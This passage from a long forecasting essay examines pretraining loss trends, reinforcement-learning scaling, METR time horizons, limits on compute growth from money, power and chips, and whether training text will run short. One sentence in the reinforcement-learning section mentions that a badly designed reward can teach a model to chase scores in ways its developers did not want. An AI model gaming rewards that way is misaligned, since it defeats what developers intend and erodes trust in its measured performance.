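Larger training runs may be part of the delayed work or a separate explanation. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considers this possibility for Anthropic's Mythos, which cost customers about five times as much as its predecessor and so may be about five times larger. A company that makes one unusually large jump in compute gets some of its future progress early, and it can't repeat a jump of that size every few months. Todd also allows that Mythos may have been a fluke, or that Anthropic had been behind and caught up. Size can't fully explain Anthropic's progress, because most of the models it released in 2026 used less training compute than outsiders had assumed.

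Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's graph is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz reports this concern and doubts it, but notes that OpenAI admits to having little held-out data. He also mentions that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, with GPT-4o, and that the graph may not be corrected for this. If each new token covers 5% more text, a model as good as GPT-4 will have a loss of 0.956 per token instead of 0.91. Two years of improvement at the pre-2026 rate would then be missing from the graph.

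This could explain why the curve was flat after GPT-4, but it doesn't explain the fall in 2026. A change of tokenizer could turn 0.90 into 0.76 by itself only if each token covered 16% less text. A change in training data is a more likely explanation. Raschka expects some future gains to come from working out how much code to include in the training data, and a developer that adds more code will probably see a lower loss on code even if the model gets no better at anything else. Anthropic's decline also sped up, on different data, which is some evidence that the fall isn't purely an artefact, though the speed-up there is much smaller.

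Loss plotted against training compute, which Raschka asks for, would do the most to settle the matter. The explanations predict different things:

| Explanation | Loss plotted against training compute | Loss over the next year |
|---|---|---|
| Faster research | Each new model has a lower loss than older methods would reach with the same compute | Keeps falling fast, or faster |
| Larger runs | Old and new models lie on the same curve, with the new ones much further along | Falls more slowly once budgets grow at their usual rate |
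| Delayed work | The curve drops once, around Spud, and then stays put | Falls more slowly once the backlog is used up |
| Measurement artefact | The break disappears on other text, or when measured per character | No reliable prediction |

Developers could also use each year's methods in a training run of the same modest size. If the loss from those runs fell at a steady rate through early 2026, faster research could not explain the break. It would also help to know when training runs finished, since release dates don't show how long a company held a model back.

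On the present evidence, delayed work combined with larger runs is the best explanation of OpenAI's break. It fits the public history and requires no additional cause. AI assistance may well have contributed, but we can't estimate how much from the loss record. Pachocki expects that a similar avalanche of pretraining advances could come as soon as 2027, and a backlog of delayed work would not easily explain a second one so soon.

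### How reinforcement learning scales

Pretraining gets a great deal of information from each unit of text. A model that reads 10,000 tokens makes 10,000 predictions, and training can correct every one. If the same model writes 10,000 tokens while attempting an RL task that ends in a pass or fail, the outcome provides at most one bit of information, and it provides the full bit only when success and failure are equally likely. When the model succeeds 1% of the time, the outcome provides an average of 0.08 bits.

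That one bit can still be far more useful than a better guess at the next word, because it shows whether the whole task was completed. Developers can get more information from each attempt by giving partial credit or by choosing tasks of suitable difficulty. But outcomes become scarcer as tasks get longer. If each attempt takes ten times as many tokens, the same compute yields a tenth as many outcomes, so training a model by trial and error on week-long projects will take much more compute than training it on short ones.

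A fixed set of tasks also runs out. Suppose the success rate on one set depends on RL compute C as

success rate = A/(1 + C₀/C)

where A is the highest rate the model can reach and C₀ is the compute that gets it halfway there. With A at 90%, spending a tenth of C₀ gives a success rate of 8%. The next three tenfold increases raise it to 45%, 82% and 89%. A developer who saw only the first two might expect the method to go on paying for years, when one more step uses up nearly all of what is left.

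To keep improving a model through reinforcement learning (RL), the developer needs new, harder tasks and reliable ways to grade them. Anthropic runs thousands of RL environments, according to 机器之心. Kaplan warns that even one badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores in ways its developers didn't want. The growth of RL therefore depends both on chips and on people or AI systems producing good tasks.

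The two stages also interact. RL makes successful behaviour more common, so it works best when the base model already succeeds occasionally. It can reinforce a solution that the model finds once in a hundred attempts, but not one that the model never finds. Better pretraining can therefore allow RL to improve performance on tasks where it previously could not, so the gains from the two stages do not simply add together. Fable 5.2, for example, probably owes part of its gain from RL to its lower pretraining loss.

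### Paying for longer reasoning

Inference compute is limited in a different way, because a developer pays for training once and spreads the cost over every user, but pays for reasoning each time a model answers. Suppose a model gains the same number of points from each tenfold increase in reasoning length, and that tokens cost $10 per million. An answer with 1,000 tokens of reasoning costs one cent. Two tenfold increases raise the cost to $1, and two more raise it to $100.

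That is far too much to spend on a quick question, but it is cheap for a job that would take an engineer a week. The limit is therefore mostly economic, and it is higher for long and valuable tasks, which matter most to forecasts of transformative AI. Repeated attempts work similarly. A model that succeeds 5% of the time will more likely than not succeed at least once in 14 independent attempts, but someone still has to recognise which attempt worked.

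Loss doesn't measure any of this. Pachocki notes that reasoning before an answer doesn't reduce a model's measured perplexity. OpenAI did find that its models could do more tasks without written reasoning as their loss fell, but this ability has grown slowly, with a time horizon that doubles only about once a year.

### The slowdown that didn't arrive in 2026

Early in 2026, the essay *METR Time Horizons* treated the recent doubling of METR's horizons every 3.5 months, instead of every seven, as a temporary burst. It argued that developers were scaling RL quickly from a low base and could probably do so for little more than another year. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 and return to the seven-month pace in 2027, or by the end of 2026 in one version of the forecast.

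The essay also mentions Ord's view that longer reasoning at inference had driven most of the recent gains, which would likewise imply an early return to the old pace. Ryan Greenblatt disputed that view. Even if the burst ended on schedule, models would keep the gains from it. Two years at the faster pace produce 6.9 doublings, compared with 3.4 at the slower pace, so models end up with horizons about ten times longer than they would have had otherwise, equivalent to two extra years of ordinary progress.

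Some early evidence pointed to a slowdown. In the discussion of the essay, one commenter noted that the horizon at an 80% success rate had grown rapidly up to o3 and then returned to its earlier slope. Claude Opus 4.6 had a very long 50% horizon, but its 80% horizon lay on the same straight line. Megan Kinniment of METR thought noise was inflating the 50% estimates for several recent models.

In the November measurements, however, Kinniment and colleagues found horizons still doubling every 3.6 months on their new and longer tasks, and neither capability index slowed noticeably. The version of the forecast in which the doubling time returned to seven months by the end of 2026 was wrong, at least for software tasks.

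A partial slowdown is harder to exclude. If the doubling time had risen steadily from 3.5 to seven months over the year, horizons would have doubled 2.4 times instead of 3.4, and would now be half as long as on the 3.5-month trend. The error on a single measurement can be larger than this difference. A trend fitted over several years also changes slowly when the growth rate changes only in the latest year.

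The reasoning behind the prediction may have been more accurate than its date. nostalgebraist suggests that large-scale RL sped up the improvement in Anthropic's scores in late 2025, just as it had sped up OpenAI's in 2024. Coding agents were too weak in 2024 for anyone to credit them with OpenAI's speed-up, so it would be odd to assume that they caused such a similar one at Anthropic. On this account, each company gets one burst of faster improvement, and the frontier kept up its pace because Anthropic took the lead just as its own burst began. OpenAI's improved pretraining could also have extended the fast period.

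If that is right, a slowdown could still come in 2027, unless another source of growth takes over. According to the essay, AI might start to accelerate research enough to make capabilities improve faster. The slowdown is predicted only once RL uses a large share of the training budget, so checking the prediction requires knowing RL's current share, which the published loss curves don't include.

The difference changes a forecast of seven more doublings by about a year. At a constant 3.6 months each, the doublings take 2.1 years. They take 2.7 years if the pace holds through 2027 and then falls by a third, as in the example where the index slows from 14 points a year to 9, and 3.1 years if the doubling time instead returns to seven months after 2027.

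## How fast training compute can grow, and what a slowdown would do

Once reinforcement learning takes a large share of the training budget, its compute can grow only as fast as the budget. Epoch AI's regularly updated *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The 90% interval is fourfold to sixfold a year.

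The recent part of this trend is based on little data, because most developers no longer publish the size of their runs. The largest run of known size is xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, which Epoch AI estimates used 5 × 10²⁶ operations. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a forum post, puts the largest models of 2026 at about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations. Runs of that size aren't typical even at the frontier. Most Claude models released in 2026 used no more than 10²⁶ operations, according to an Anthropic statement quoted in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026).

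### Spending, chips and time

Training compute is the money spent on a run multiplied by the operations each dollar buys. Epoch AI finds that the cost of frontier runs grows 3.5-fold a year and that chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Their product is 5.2, close to the observed fivefold annual growth in compute. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for about three quarters of that growth. Performance per dollar has risen unevenly. It barely moved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

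According to Epoch AI, training runs have also become longer by a factor of 1.4 a year. A developer that pays for each hour of chip time pays more for a longer run, so the spending figure already includes this growth. Dividing the fivefold annual growth in training compute by 1.4 leaves 3.6-fold growth from using more and faster chips.

Run length can't grow for much longer, because a developer that starts early is stuck with old chips and old methods. Suppose a run must finish on a fixed date and lasts T years, while chips and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate g. The effective compute of the run is then proportional to

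T·exp(−gT)

which is largest when T = 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware 1.35-fold, so g is ln 3 + ln 1.35, or 1.40, and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. On current trends, frontier runs reach that length around May 2027, though the 90% interval extends from August 2025 to September 2029. Faster algorithmic progress shortens the limit, to less than six months if algorithms improve sixfold a year. After that, compute would grow 3.6-fold a year unless developers added chips faster than they do now.

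### Money

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) is the usual baseline for judging these limits. The largest training runs then used about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, and the study examined whether that figure could keep growing fourfold a year for six more years, to 2 × 10²⁹. It concluded that this was technically feasible, and that power was likely to run short first and chips second. Delays in passing signals between chips would matter only above about 3 × 10³⁰ operations.

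On that path, the largest run in late 2026 would use about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations. This matches the forum estimate, so the projection has held up well if that estimate is right. Reaching 2 × 10²⁹ by the end of 2030 would take another 150-fold increase, or 3.5-fold a year.

The 2024 study left open whether anyone would pay the hundreds of billions of dollars such a cluster would cost. Spending has since reached that scale, but it is spread across many companies. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the largest cloud companies would invest nearly $700 billion in 2026. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that total investment in AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output.

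According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, investment by five of the largest cloud companies was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Further growth in investment therefore depends on lenders and shareholders.

Investors have so far been willing to finance the growth of AI compute. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes a $50 billion construction programme that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Investors committed almost all of that sum as debt. The largest part was $34.5 billion for Google-designed chips that Anthropic would lease. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, agreed to cover most of the lenders' losses on $30 billion if Anthropic stopped paying. Lenders accepted 5.75% interest on most of this protected debt. They asked 8.5% for the remaining $4.5 billion, which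 is unprotected and last in line for repayment, so they were evidently willing to take on Anthropic's credit risk at a higher rate.

Revenue growth has since made the bet look better. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $105 billion in August, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. Compute spending is growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You). Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit, which seems right for 2027. But when suppliers guarantee their customers' debts, a bad year for AI companies also hurts the suppliers, and investors could withdraw from all of them at once.

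### Electric power

The 2024 study estimated that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations in 2030 would need about 6 gigawatts. It started from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips drawing 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would use 5,000 times as many operations. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, lower-precision arithmetic to double the efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the required power by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama's.

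Epoch AI expected single sites of 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030, and about 30 gigawatts across all American AI data centres, with perhaps a third going to the company with the largest share. OpenAI's capacity tripled in both 2024 and 2025, reaching 1.9 gigawatts, and its internal forecast for 2027 is in the low double digits of gigawatts. If it meets that forecast, it will have as much power in 2027 as Epoch AI expected the leading company to have in 2030.

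The study deliberately relied on utilities' cautious plans. It also listed obstacles to moving faster, including that a transmission line takes about ten years to complete and a new power plant waits an average of five years to connect to the grid. Companies can avoid some of these delays by building gas or solar plants beside their data centres, usually in under two years. Epoch AI estimated that power would add about 40% to the cost of the chips by 2030, which is a large expense but a small obstacle for a company that can afford the chips. The largest sites in late 2026 are still approaching one gigawatt, so a 6-gigawatt run would need several of them together.

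### Chip production

The 2024 study expected the number of AI chips produced to grow by 30% to 100% a year, and each chip to become 44% faster a year. Combined, these rates would make new computing power grow 1.9- to 2.9-fold a year. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that it has actually grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after a surge of about sixfold in 2023.

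The study estimated that the world would need the equivalent of about 100 million H100s to support the 2030 run, of which one developer might use 20 million. Manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million by the end of 2025, roughly two thirds of them that year. If annual sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, total sales will pass 100 million during 2027.

Chips are still scarce because demand has grown even faster. The hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* finds that demand for model output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. When developers use more chips to serve customers, they have fewer left for training.

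OpenAI and Anthropic have increased their compute faster than the chip industry has increased its output, by taking a larger share of that output. At the end of 2025 they used between 15% and 20% of the world's operating AI compute. To illustrate how long this can continue, Epoch AI assumes that they start with a 20% share and that their compute grows fourfold a year while the world's grows threefold. Their share then doubles in about two and a half years and reaches 80% within five. If the world's stock instead grows 2.5-fold a year, in line with recent sales, their share reaches 80% in three years, at the end of 2028.

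From then on, their compute can't grow much faster than the industry's. To keep compute growing fourfold a year, investors would have to raise worldwide spending 2.7-fold a year, with better chips supplying the remaining factor of 1.49. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would reach $2.7 trillion in 2028, $7 trillion in 2029 and $19 trillion in 2030, about a sixth of today's world output. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI has already begun to speed up economic growth dramatically. Otherwise, frontier compute growth will probably slow towards 2.5-fold a year around the end of the decade. If spending stops growing, new capacity will still grow by about half each year as chips improve.

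### Why growth can slow without reaching a limit

Growth could slow sooner because larger projects take longer. In *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025), Epoch AI starts by observing that nobody will pay for a thousandfold expansion at once, because the returns are too uncertain. Investors prefer to pay for perhaps ten times as much compute, wait until the resulting models are on sale, and then decide about the next step.

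Overall, each tenfold increase in the cost of a training project adds about a year to the time it takes. A company can rent $30 million worth of chips almost immediately, and buying up to $1 billion worth takes about half a year. A $3 billion project requires a new data centre, which takes one to two years to build. A project of $10 billion to $30 billion requires a data centre and a power plant, which take two to three years. A $300 billion project requires new chip factories, which take four to five years.

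Suppose the first tenfold increase in training compute takes two years, the second three and the third four. Compute grows 3.2-fold a year during the first step, 2.2-fold during the second and 1.8-fold during the third. It keeps growing, but the thousandfold increase takes nine years instead of the six it would have taken at the original pace.

Epoch AI applied the argument to OpenAI, which then had over $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2-fold a year. If that growth continued, the stock would reach a trillion dollars around 2030, but longer lead times delay this to about 2035. The size of this delay is debatable. Reaching a trillion dollars takes less than a hundredfold increase, so adding one year for each tenfold increase would delay it only to about 2032. Epoch AI gets 2035 by letting the delays accumulate from one step to the next, which lowers average growth to 1.5-fold a year.

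The argument depends on both slow construction and investors who wait. Construction times have been roughly as expected. Epoch AI now estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes 2.1 years to build, although xAI built its first Colossus site in 122 days. The largest site now has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, and according to Epoch AI, that record has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that pace it would reach about 6 million by January 2028, but Meta's Hyperion, the large site Epoch AI highlights for that date, should have 3.7 million. This shortfall may be an early sign of longer lead times.

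Investors, however, financed Anthropic's programme before its revenue surged, and spending at both OpenAI and Anthropic has grown faster than 2.2-fold, the rate that the argument predicted would fall. If growth in total compute slows, developers can also keep training compute growing quickly for a while by giving training a larger share of their chips. Epoch AI thought in 2025 that this could sustain fivefold growth in training compute for another year or two. Its longer report, *AI in 2030*, still considered it feasible for the main trends to continue to the end of the decade, and named investor sentiment, regulation and shortages of chips or energy among the most likely reasons for a slowdown.

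### From slower compute to a later date

To estimate how much a compute slowdown would delay AI progress, a forecaster has to know how much of past progress depended on compute. Whitfill and colleagues derive this from the fact that METR's time horizon and OpenAI's research compute, which includes both training runs and experiments, each grew at a constant rate up to 2025. The time horizon doubled every seven months.

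In their model, the horizon grows γ times as fast as effective compute. They assume that better algorithms come from experiments and that only compute limits how many experiments a developer can run. The growth rate of algorithmic progress then settles at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute, within months if compute grows as quickly as it has recently.

They also assume that developers divide research compute between training and experiments in fixed proportions, so both parts grow at the same rate, g_R. The growth rate of the horizon, g_Y, is then

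g_Y = γ·(1 + λ/β)·g_R

Since g_Y and g_R were both constant, γ must have been constant too. If it stays constant, the growth of the horizon is proportional to the growth of compute, and the past supplies the ratio:

future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth)

OpenAI's compute and horizons grew at nearly the same rate, so the ratio is close to one. But any two quantities that grow exponentially have a constant ratio of growth rates, whether or not one causes the other. The causal claim therefore depends on the assumption about experiments.

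Whitfill and colleagues therefore looked for separate evidence that γ is constant. If it is, the logarithm of the horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute among models trained by the same methods. They tested this on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, estimating most of the horizons from benchmark scores. Across 30 data points and about four orders of magnitude in compute, a single slope explained 91% of the variation within each combination of family and benchmark.

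The line flattened somewhat at the top, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, which left the largest model with too little data for its size. Correcting for this raised the figure to 95%. The estimated γ is 0.454, so ten times the compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long, and doubling the horizon takes 4.6 times the compute. A curve with a falling γ fitted slightly better still. The test covered only two model families, neither of them reasoning models, so it can't show whether the same slope applies to models trained heavily with reinforcement learning.

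Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's spending plans, which The Information reported in September 2025, and assumed that chips would keep improving at their past rate. Under these assumptions, compute would grow at roughly its historical pace until about 2028 and more slowly after that. Models would reach a 50% success rate on one-month tasks in 2033, rather than in 2029 as on the simple trend. They would reach 80% on those tasks seven years later than on the trend.

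The delay is longer at the higher success rate because more of the necessary progress falls in the slow period. The published dates imply that the pace drops to roughly a third. At that pace, each doubling after 2028 takes 21 months instead of seven, adding 14 months to the delay. GPT-5's 80% horizon was about two and a half doublings behind its 50% horizon. At 14 months each, these doublings add almost three years, which accounts for the difference between a four-year delay and a seven-year one.

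If γ falls, each doubling needs more compute than the last, and the model's delay for one-week tasks at 50% success grows from two years to seven.

### The forecast against the measurements of 2026

The model predicts little slowdown before 2028, so its forecast for 2026 is close to the old trend, in which time horizons double every seven months. Starting from GPT-5's time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025, that trend reaches a 40-hour working week around the start of 2028. Models had reportedly reached 40 hours by November 2026, and METR's latest estimate of the doubling time is 3.6 months, about half that of the old trend.

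The figures for compute may account for part of the gap. A seven-month doubling time is 3.3-fold growth a year, while OpenAI's total compute grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. Anthropic's spending has grown fourfold a year, which implies five- to sixfold growth in compute because chips have also improved. With a ratio of one, fourfold growth in compute gives a doubling time of 6 months and sixfold growth gives 4.6 months. Part of the gap remains unexplained, and that part could be larger than these figures suggest because the totals include compute for serving customers.

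The ratio itself must therefore have changed. Epoch AI found that METR's horizons began growing faster in late 2024, but the growth of compute did not jump to match, and the growth of chip sales had fallen sharply since 2023. The acceleration undermines the first of the two facts in the derivation, that horizons had grown at a constant rate, and therefore the argument that γ must be constant.

Reinforcement learning may have changed how much horizon a developer gets from each unit of compute, and so may inference compute, which the model leaves out. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a simulated cyberattack that would take an expert about 20 hours. No AI model completed it with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. Measured progress from one model to the next was also faster at larger budgets, so part of the measured pace may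 come from testers and customers paying for longer attempts.

The remaining candidate is research labour. The model assumes that more or better researchers can't speed up algorithmic progress without more compute, which rules out a feedback loop in which AI keeps improving AI on a fixed stock of chips. Whitfill and colleagues relaxed this assumption in an appendix by adding human staff, whose numbers at OpenAI were growing 1.6-fold a year. Halving the growth of compute then cut the growth of the horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. AI systems that do research could make a far greater difference, because a developer can expand their work much faster than it can hire people.

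There is some evidence of this at Anthropic. According to a summary by Globaia, METR attributes about 80% of the company's recent speed-up to AI and rules out faster growth in training compute as a cause. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, replies that a company with more productive researchers would also buy more compute for their experiments, and that accounting for this lowers AI's share to less than half. Tadepalli's explanation is closer to the original model because experiments again account for much of the speed-up.

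The measurements of 2026 show that one of the model's inputs, the fixed ratio of past growth rates, was wrong. They don't test its main claim, that a fall in compute growth would slow progress proportionally, because compute growth hasn't yet fallen at the leading companies. The date of the slowdown, another input, may need revision. *AI: Anthropic's $517B vs OpenAI's $750B Compute Race* (Parekh, 2026) describes commitments far beyond what either company was spending in 2025, though signed contracts don't guarantee that suppliers will deliver the chips on time.

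### How the delay depends on timing

If the proportional rule holds, a compute slowdown delays nearby milestones much less when the horizon starts out growing faster. The table gives the number of years, counted from the end of 2026, that the horizon takes to double seven times, from 16 hours to about 2,000. Compute grows fourfold a year until the slowdown, after which the horizon grows proportionally more slowly. Compute growth of 2.5-fold a year corresponds to a developer that can expand only as fast as chip sales are now growing, and 1.5-fold to one whose spending has stopped growing.

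| Compute growth per year after the slowdown | Doubling every 3.6 months, slowdown after 1 year | Doubling every 3.6 months, slowdown after 2 years | Doubling every 7 months, slowdown after 1 year | Doubling every 7 months, slowdown after 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold (no slowdown) | 2.1 | 2.1 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| 2.5-fold | 2.7 | 2.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 |
| 1.5-fold | 4.8 | 2.3 | 11.5 | 9.1 |

At the recent pace, models complete almost all seven doublings before the end of 2028, so a severe slowdown at that point delays the rest by only about three months. At the seven-month pace, the same slowdown causes a five-year delay. A severe slowdown at the end of 2027 causes a substantial delay at either pace, whether it comes from a loss of investor confidence or a deliberate pause.

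A fast start does less to limit the delay for more distant milestones. Once compute growth falls to 1.5-fold, each further doubling takes about a year even in the faster forecast, so a threshold four doublings beyond 2,000 hours would arrive around 2033 instead of early 2030. AI research labour that could replace scarce compute would shorten these delays, while a falling γ would lengthen them.

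## Whether training data will run short

Frontier training compute grows four- to fivefold a year, and under the Chinchilla rule every fourfold increase requires twice as much text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) puts the web's growth at only 3% a year. Developers who run out of fresh text can keep buying chips, but each extra operation will lower the loss by less than the fitted curves predict.

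The penalty for finite data in the loss formula, B/D^β, doesn't depend on model size, N, so a developer with a fixed amount of text can shrink only the penalty for finite model size. With the corrected constants, Chinchilla's loss of 1.97 nats is the sum of an irreducible 1.817, a size penalty of 0.081 and a data penalty of 0.075. The table compares growing both the model and the text with growing only the model.

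| Compute, relative to Chinchilla | Loss when model and text both grow | Loss when only the model grows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.974 | 1.974 |
| 10 times | 1.921 | 1.929 |
| 100 times | 1.886 | 1.909 |
| 1,000 times | 1.863 | 1.900 |
| Unlimited | 1.817 | 1.892 |

If the amount of text is fixed, 100 times the compute improves a model only about as much as 20 times would if model size and data grew together. Even an infinitely large model would only match the result of growing both with about 60 times the compute. This limit is roughly the same for any amount of text, provided the developer starts from the best split between model size and data.

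### How much text there is

In *Will we run out of data?* (2022, revised 2024), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues estimated the stock of public human-written text from the size of the web. Google's index holds about 250 billion pages averaging 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token is about four bytes. Allowing for the uncertainty in each figure, they estimated 510 trillion tokens (95% interval 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion), growing by at most 10% a year. They judged that 10% to 40% of this text is good enough to train on once duplicates are removed, and that training on it repeatedly could increase the effective stock three- to fivefold. Villalobos and colleagues (2024) put the resulting effective stock at about 300 trillion tokens (90% interval 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion).

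The largest datasets then held 10 to 15 trillion tokens, and dataset sizes had been growing 2.4-fold a year. The team gave equal weight to an extrapolation of that trend and a projection from training compute, C, which puts dataset size at D = √(20C/6) tokens, assuming 20 tokens per parameter. On the median estimate, demand reaches the stock of text in 2028, with an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032, when a training run uses about 5 × 10²⁸ operations. Developers who train smaller models on five times as many tokens per parameter would use up the stock sooner, in 2027, at 6 × 10²⁷ operations.

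An earlier paper, *Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022), projected that high-quality text would run out before 2026. The projected date moved later partly because researchers found that carefully filtered web pages can train better models than curated collections of books and papers, which made the estimated stock five times larger. They also found that models can usefully read the same text several times, which multiplied the stock by another two to five.

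Elon Musk has since claimed that AI has exhausted all human training data, and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever has spoken of "peak data". OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* disputes both. The compute figures also suggest that the stock will last a while longer. At 20 tokens per parameter, the largest runs of 2026, at about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations, would need 66 trillion tokens, and a run of 10²⁶ operations, as large as most Claude models of 2026, would need only 18 trillion. If compute grows fourfold a year, the largest runs will reach 5 × 10²⁸ operations in mid-2029, which would use up the stock. With five times as many tokens per parameter, they will use it up in early 2028. Pretraining losses at OpenAI and Anthropic also fell faster in 2026 than before, which would be surprising if data were severely short.

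Training runs may need to repeat data sooner than those dates suggest. The 300 trillion figure includes each page three to five times, so it represents only 60 to 100 trillion distinct tokens. A 66-trillion-token run could already use most of them.

### Reading the same text again

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, with 10 million to 9 billion parameters and up to 900 billion tokens, and varied how much of the text was new. One of their largest models read 44 billion tokens four times. Its loss was only 0.5% higher than that of an equally large model that read 178 billion tokens once. They summarised the declining value of repeats in a formula for effective data:

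D′ = U + U·R\*·(1 − exp(−R/R\*))

When a model trains repeatedly on the same text, each repeat is worth roughly a fifteenth less than the one before, according to a fitted estimate. Four passes over a dataset are worth one pass over 3.7 times as much new text. Sixteen passes are worth 10.5 times as much new text, and no number of passes is worth more than 16 times.

Under this formula, repeating data can stop helping but can never hurt, although some of the team's models got worse when trained on the same text too many times. These models were overfitting, which means they learned the particular text instead of patterns that hold elsewhere. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) added a penalty for overfitting. In its simplest form, the penalty is proportional to R·N/U. They then used each law to choose a model size and number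 of passes, and trained the resulting models. With 500 million distinct tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, the older law led to 950 million parameters and seven passes. The new law led to 2.2 billion parameters and three passes, and the resulting model predicted unseen text better.

*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) found that a second pass through the training data is worth 87% to 102% as much as new text. But on a fixed dataset, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to four for one with 2 billion. Frontier developers would be training ever larger models on a fixed stock of text, so if the decline continues at their scale, the estimate that repetition can extend the supply of web text three- to fivefold is too optimistic.

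Better training methods can partly offset a shortage of training data. Kim and colleagues studied how well a developer with unlimited compute could train a model on 200 million tokens. With ordinary settings, a model of 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one of 600 million. Much stronger weight decay, which keeps a model's parameters small, fixed this, and averaging the predictions of several separately trained models helped further. Five models of 1.4 billion parameters together did as well as ordinary training would with 3.75 times as much text. Extrapolating to infinitely many infinitely large models raises the factor to 5.17. The team also trained one small model to imitate eight others, which kept 83% of the benefit of combining them, so users wouldn't have to run all eight.

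The gain was larger in a test on mathematics. The combined answers of eight models, each trained further on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text, beat those of a model trained on 73 billion. The team counts this as a 17.5-fold gain, but some of it came from better settings that the larger run didn't use.

When compute grows fourfold a year, cutting the need for text by a factor of 3.75 postpones a shortage by 1.9 years, and cutting it by a factor of 5.17 postpones the shortage by 2.4 years. A developer can gain this delay only once, and training the additional models takes compute. The experiments used at most 1.6 billion tokens, and a frontier run would use tens of thousands of times more.

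### Text written by models

Developers can also use a model to rewrite web pages in other formats, such as tutorials or questions and answers. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained over 1,000 models on different mixtures of web and synthetic text. At larger data budgets, models trained on one third rewritten text and two thirds web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone. Rewritten text by itself was no better than web text, and textbook-style text that a model wrote from scratch was worse.

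The rewriting model may only pass on knowledge from its own training data, which wouldn't help a developer whose models are already the best. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) largely ruled this out in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*. Each rewriting model was no larger than the model trained on its rewrites, and both learned from the same 5 billion tokens. The only outside help was a small sample of a stronger model's rewrites. Adding the rewritten text still worked better than repeating the original data at every model size up to 3 billion parameters. For the largest model, the best share of rewritten text rose from 13% to 71% as the compute budget grew.

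Researchers disagree about whether paraphrasing training text helps at frontier scale. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) extrapolated from models of up to 600 million parameters and concluded that paraphrasing stops helping at about 7 billion. Roberts and colleagues reply that their 22-billion-parameter model did better with 32% rewritten text than with none. But that model had plenty of natural text. Its gain was also largest on code, and the model that did the rewriting had been trained on much better code. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether paraphrasing would help a developer who has used up the web.

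The gains from synthetic text can also level off. In *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* (Zeyu Qin and colleagues, 2025), the gains from synthetic mathematics did so near 300 billion tokens. Longer synthetic documents may raise that limit. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) reports that they cut the need for real text by a factor of up to 1.8, compared with 1.48 for simple rewrites, though only for a model with 300 million parameters.

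The best-known danger of synthetic data is model collapse, in which models deteriorate over generations of training on one another's output. Something that makes up one part in a million of the original text has a 37% chance of being absent from a million samples, and a model trained only on those samples can't restore it. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) found this decline in a small language model, but it was minor when training kept 10% of the original data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer et al., 2024) found that loss rose when each generation's text replaced the earlier data, but not when it was added to that data.

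Theorists still disagree about how generally accumulating data prevents model collapse, and *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites work arguing that it only delays collapse. They also disagree about what collapse is, and *Position* (2025) counts eight definitions. Collapse looks avoidable for developers, who can keep their old human text and filter what they add. But a developer short of data needs synthetic text that makes models better, and avoiding collapse only keeps them from getting worse.

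### Images, experts and practice tasks

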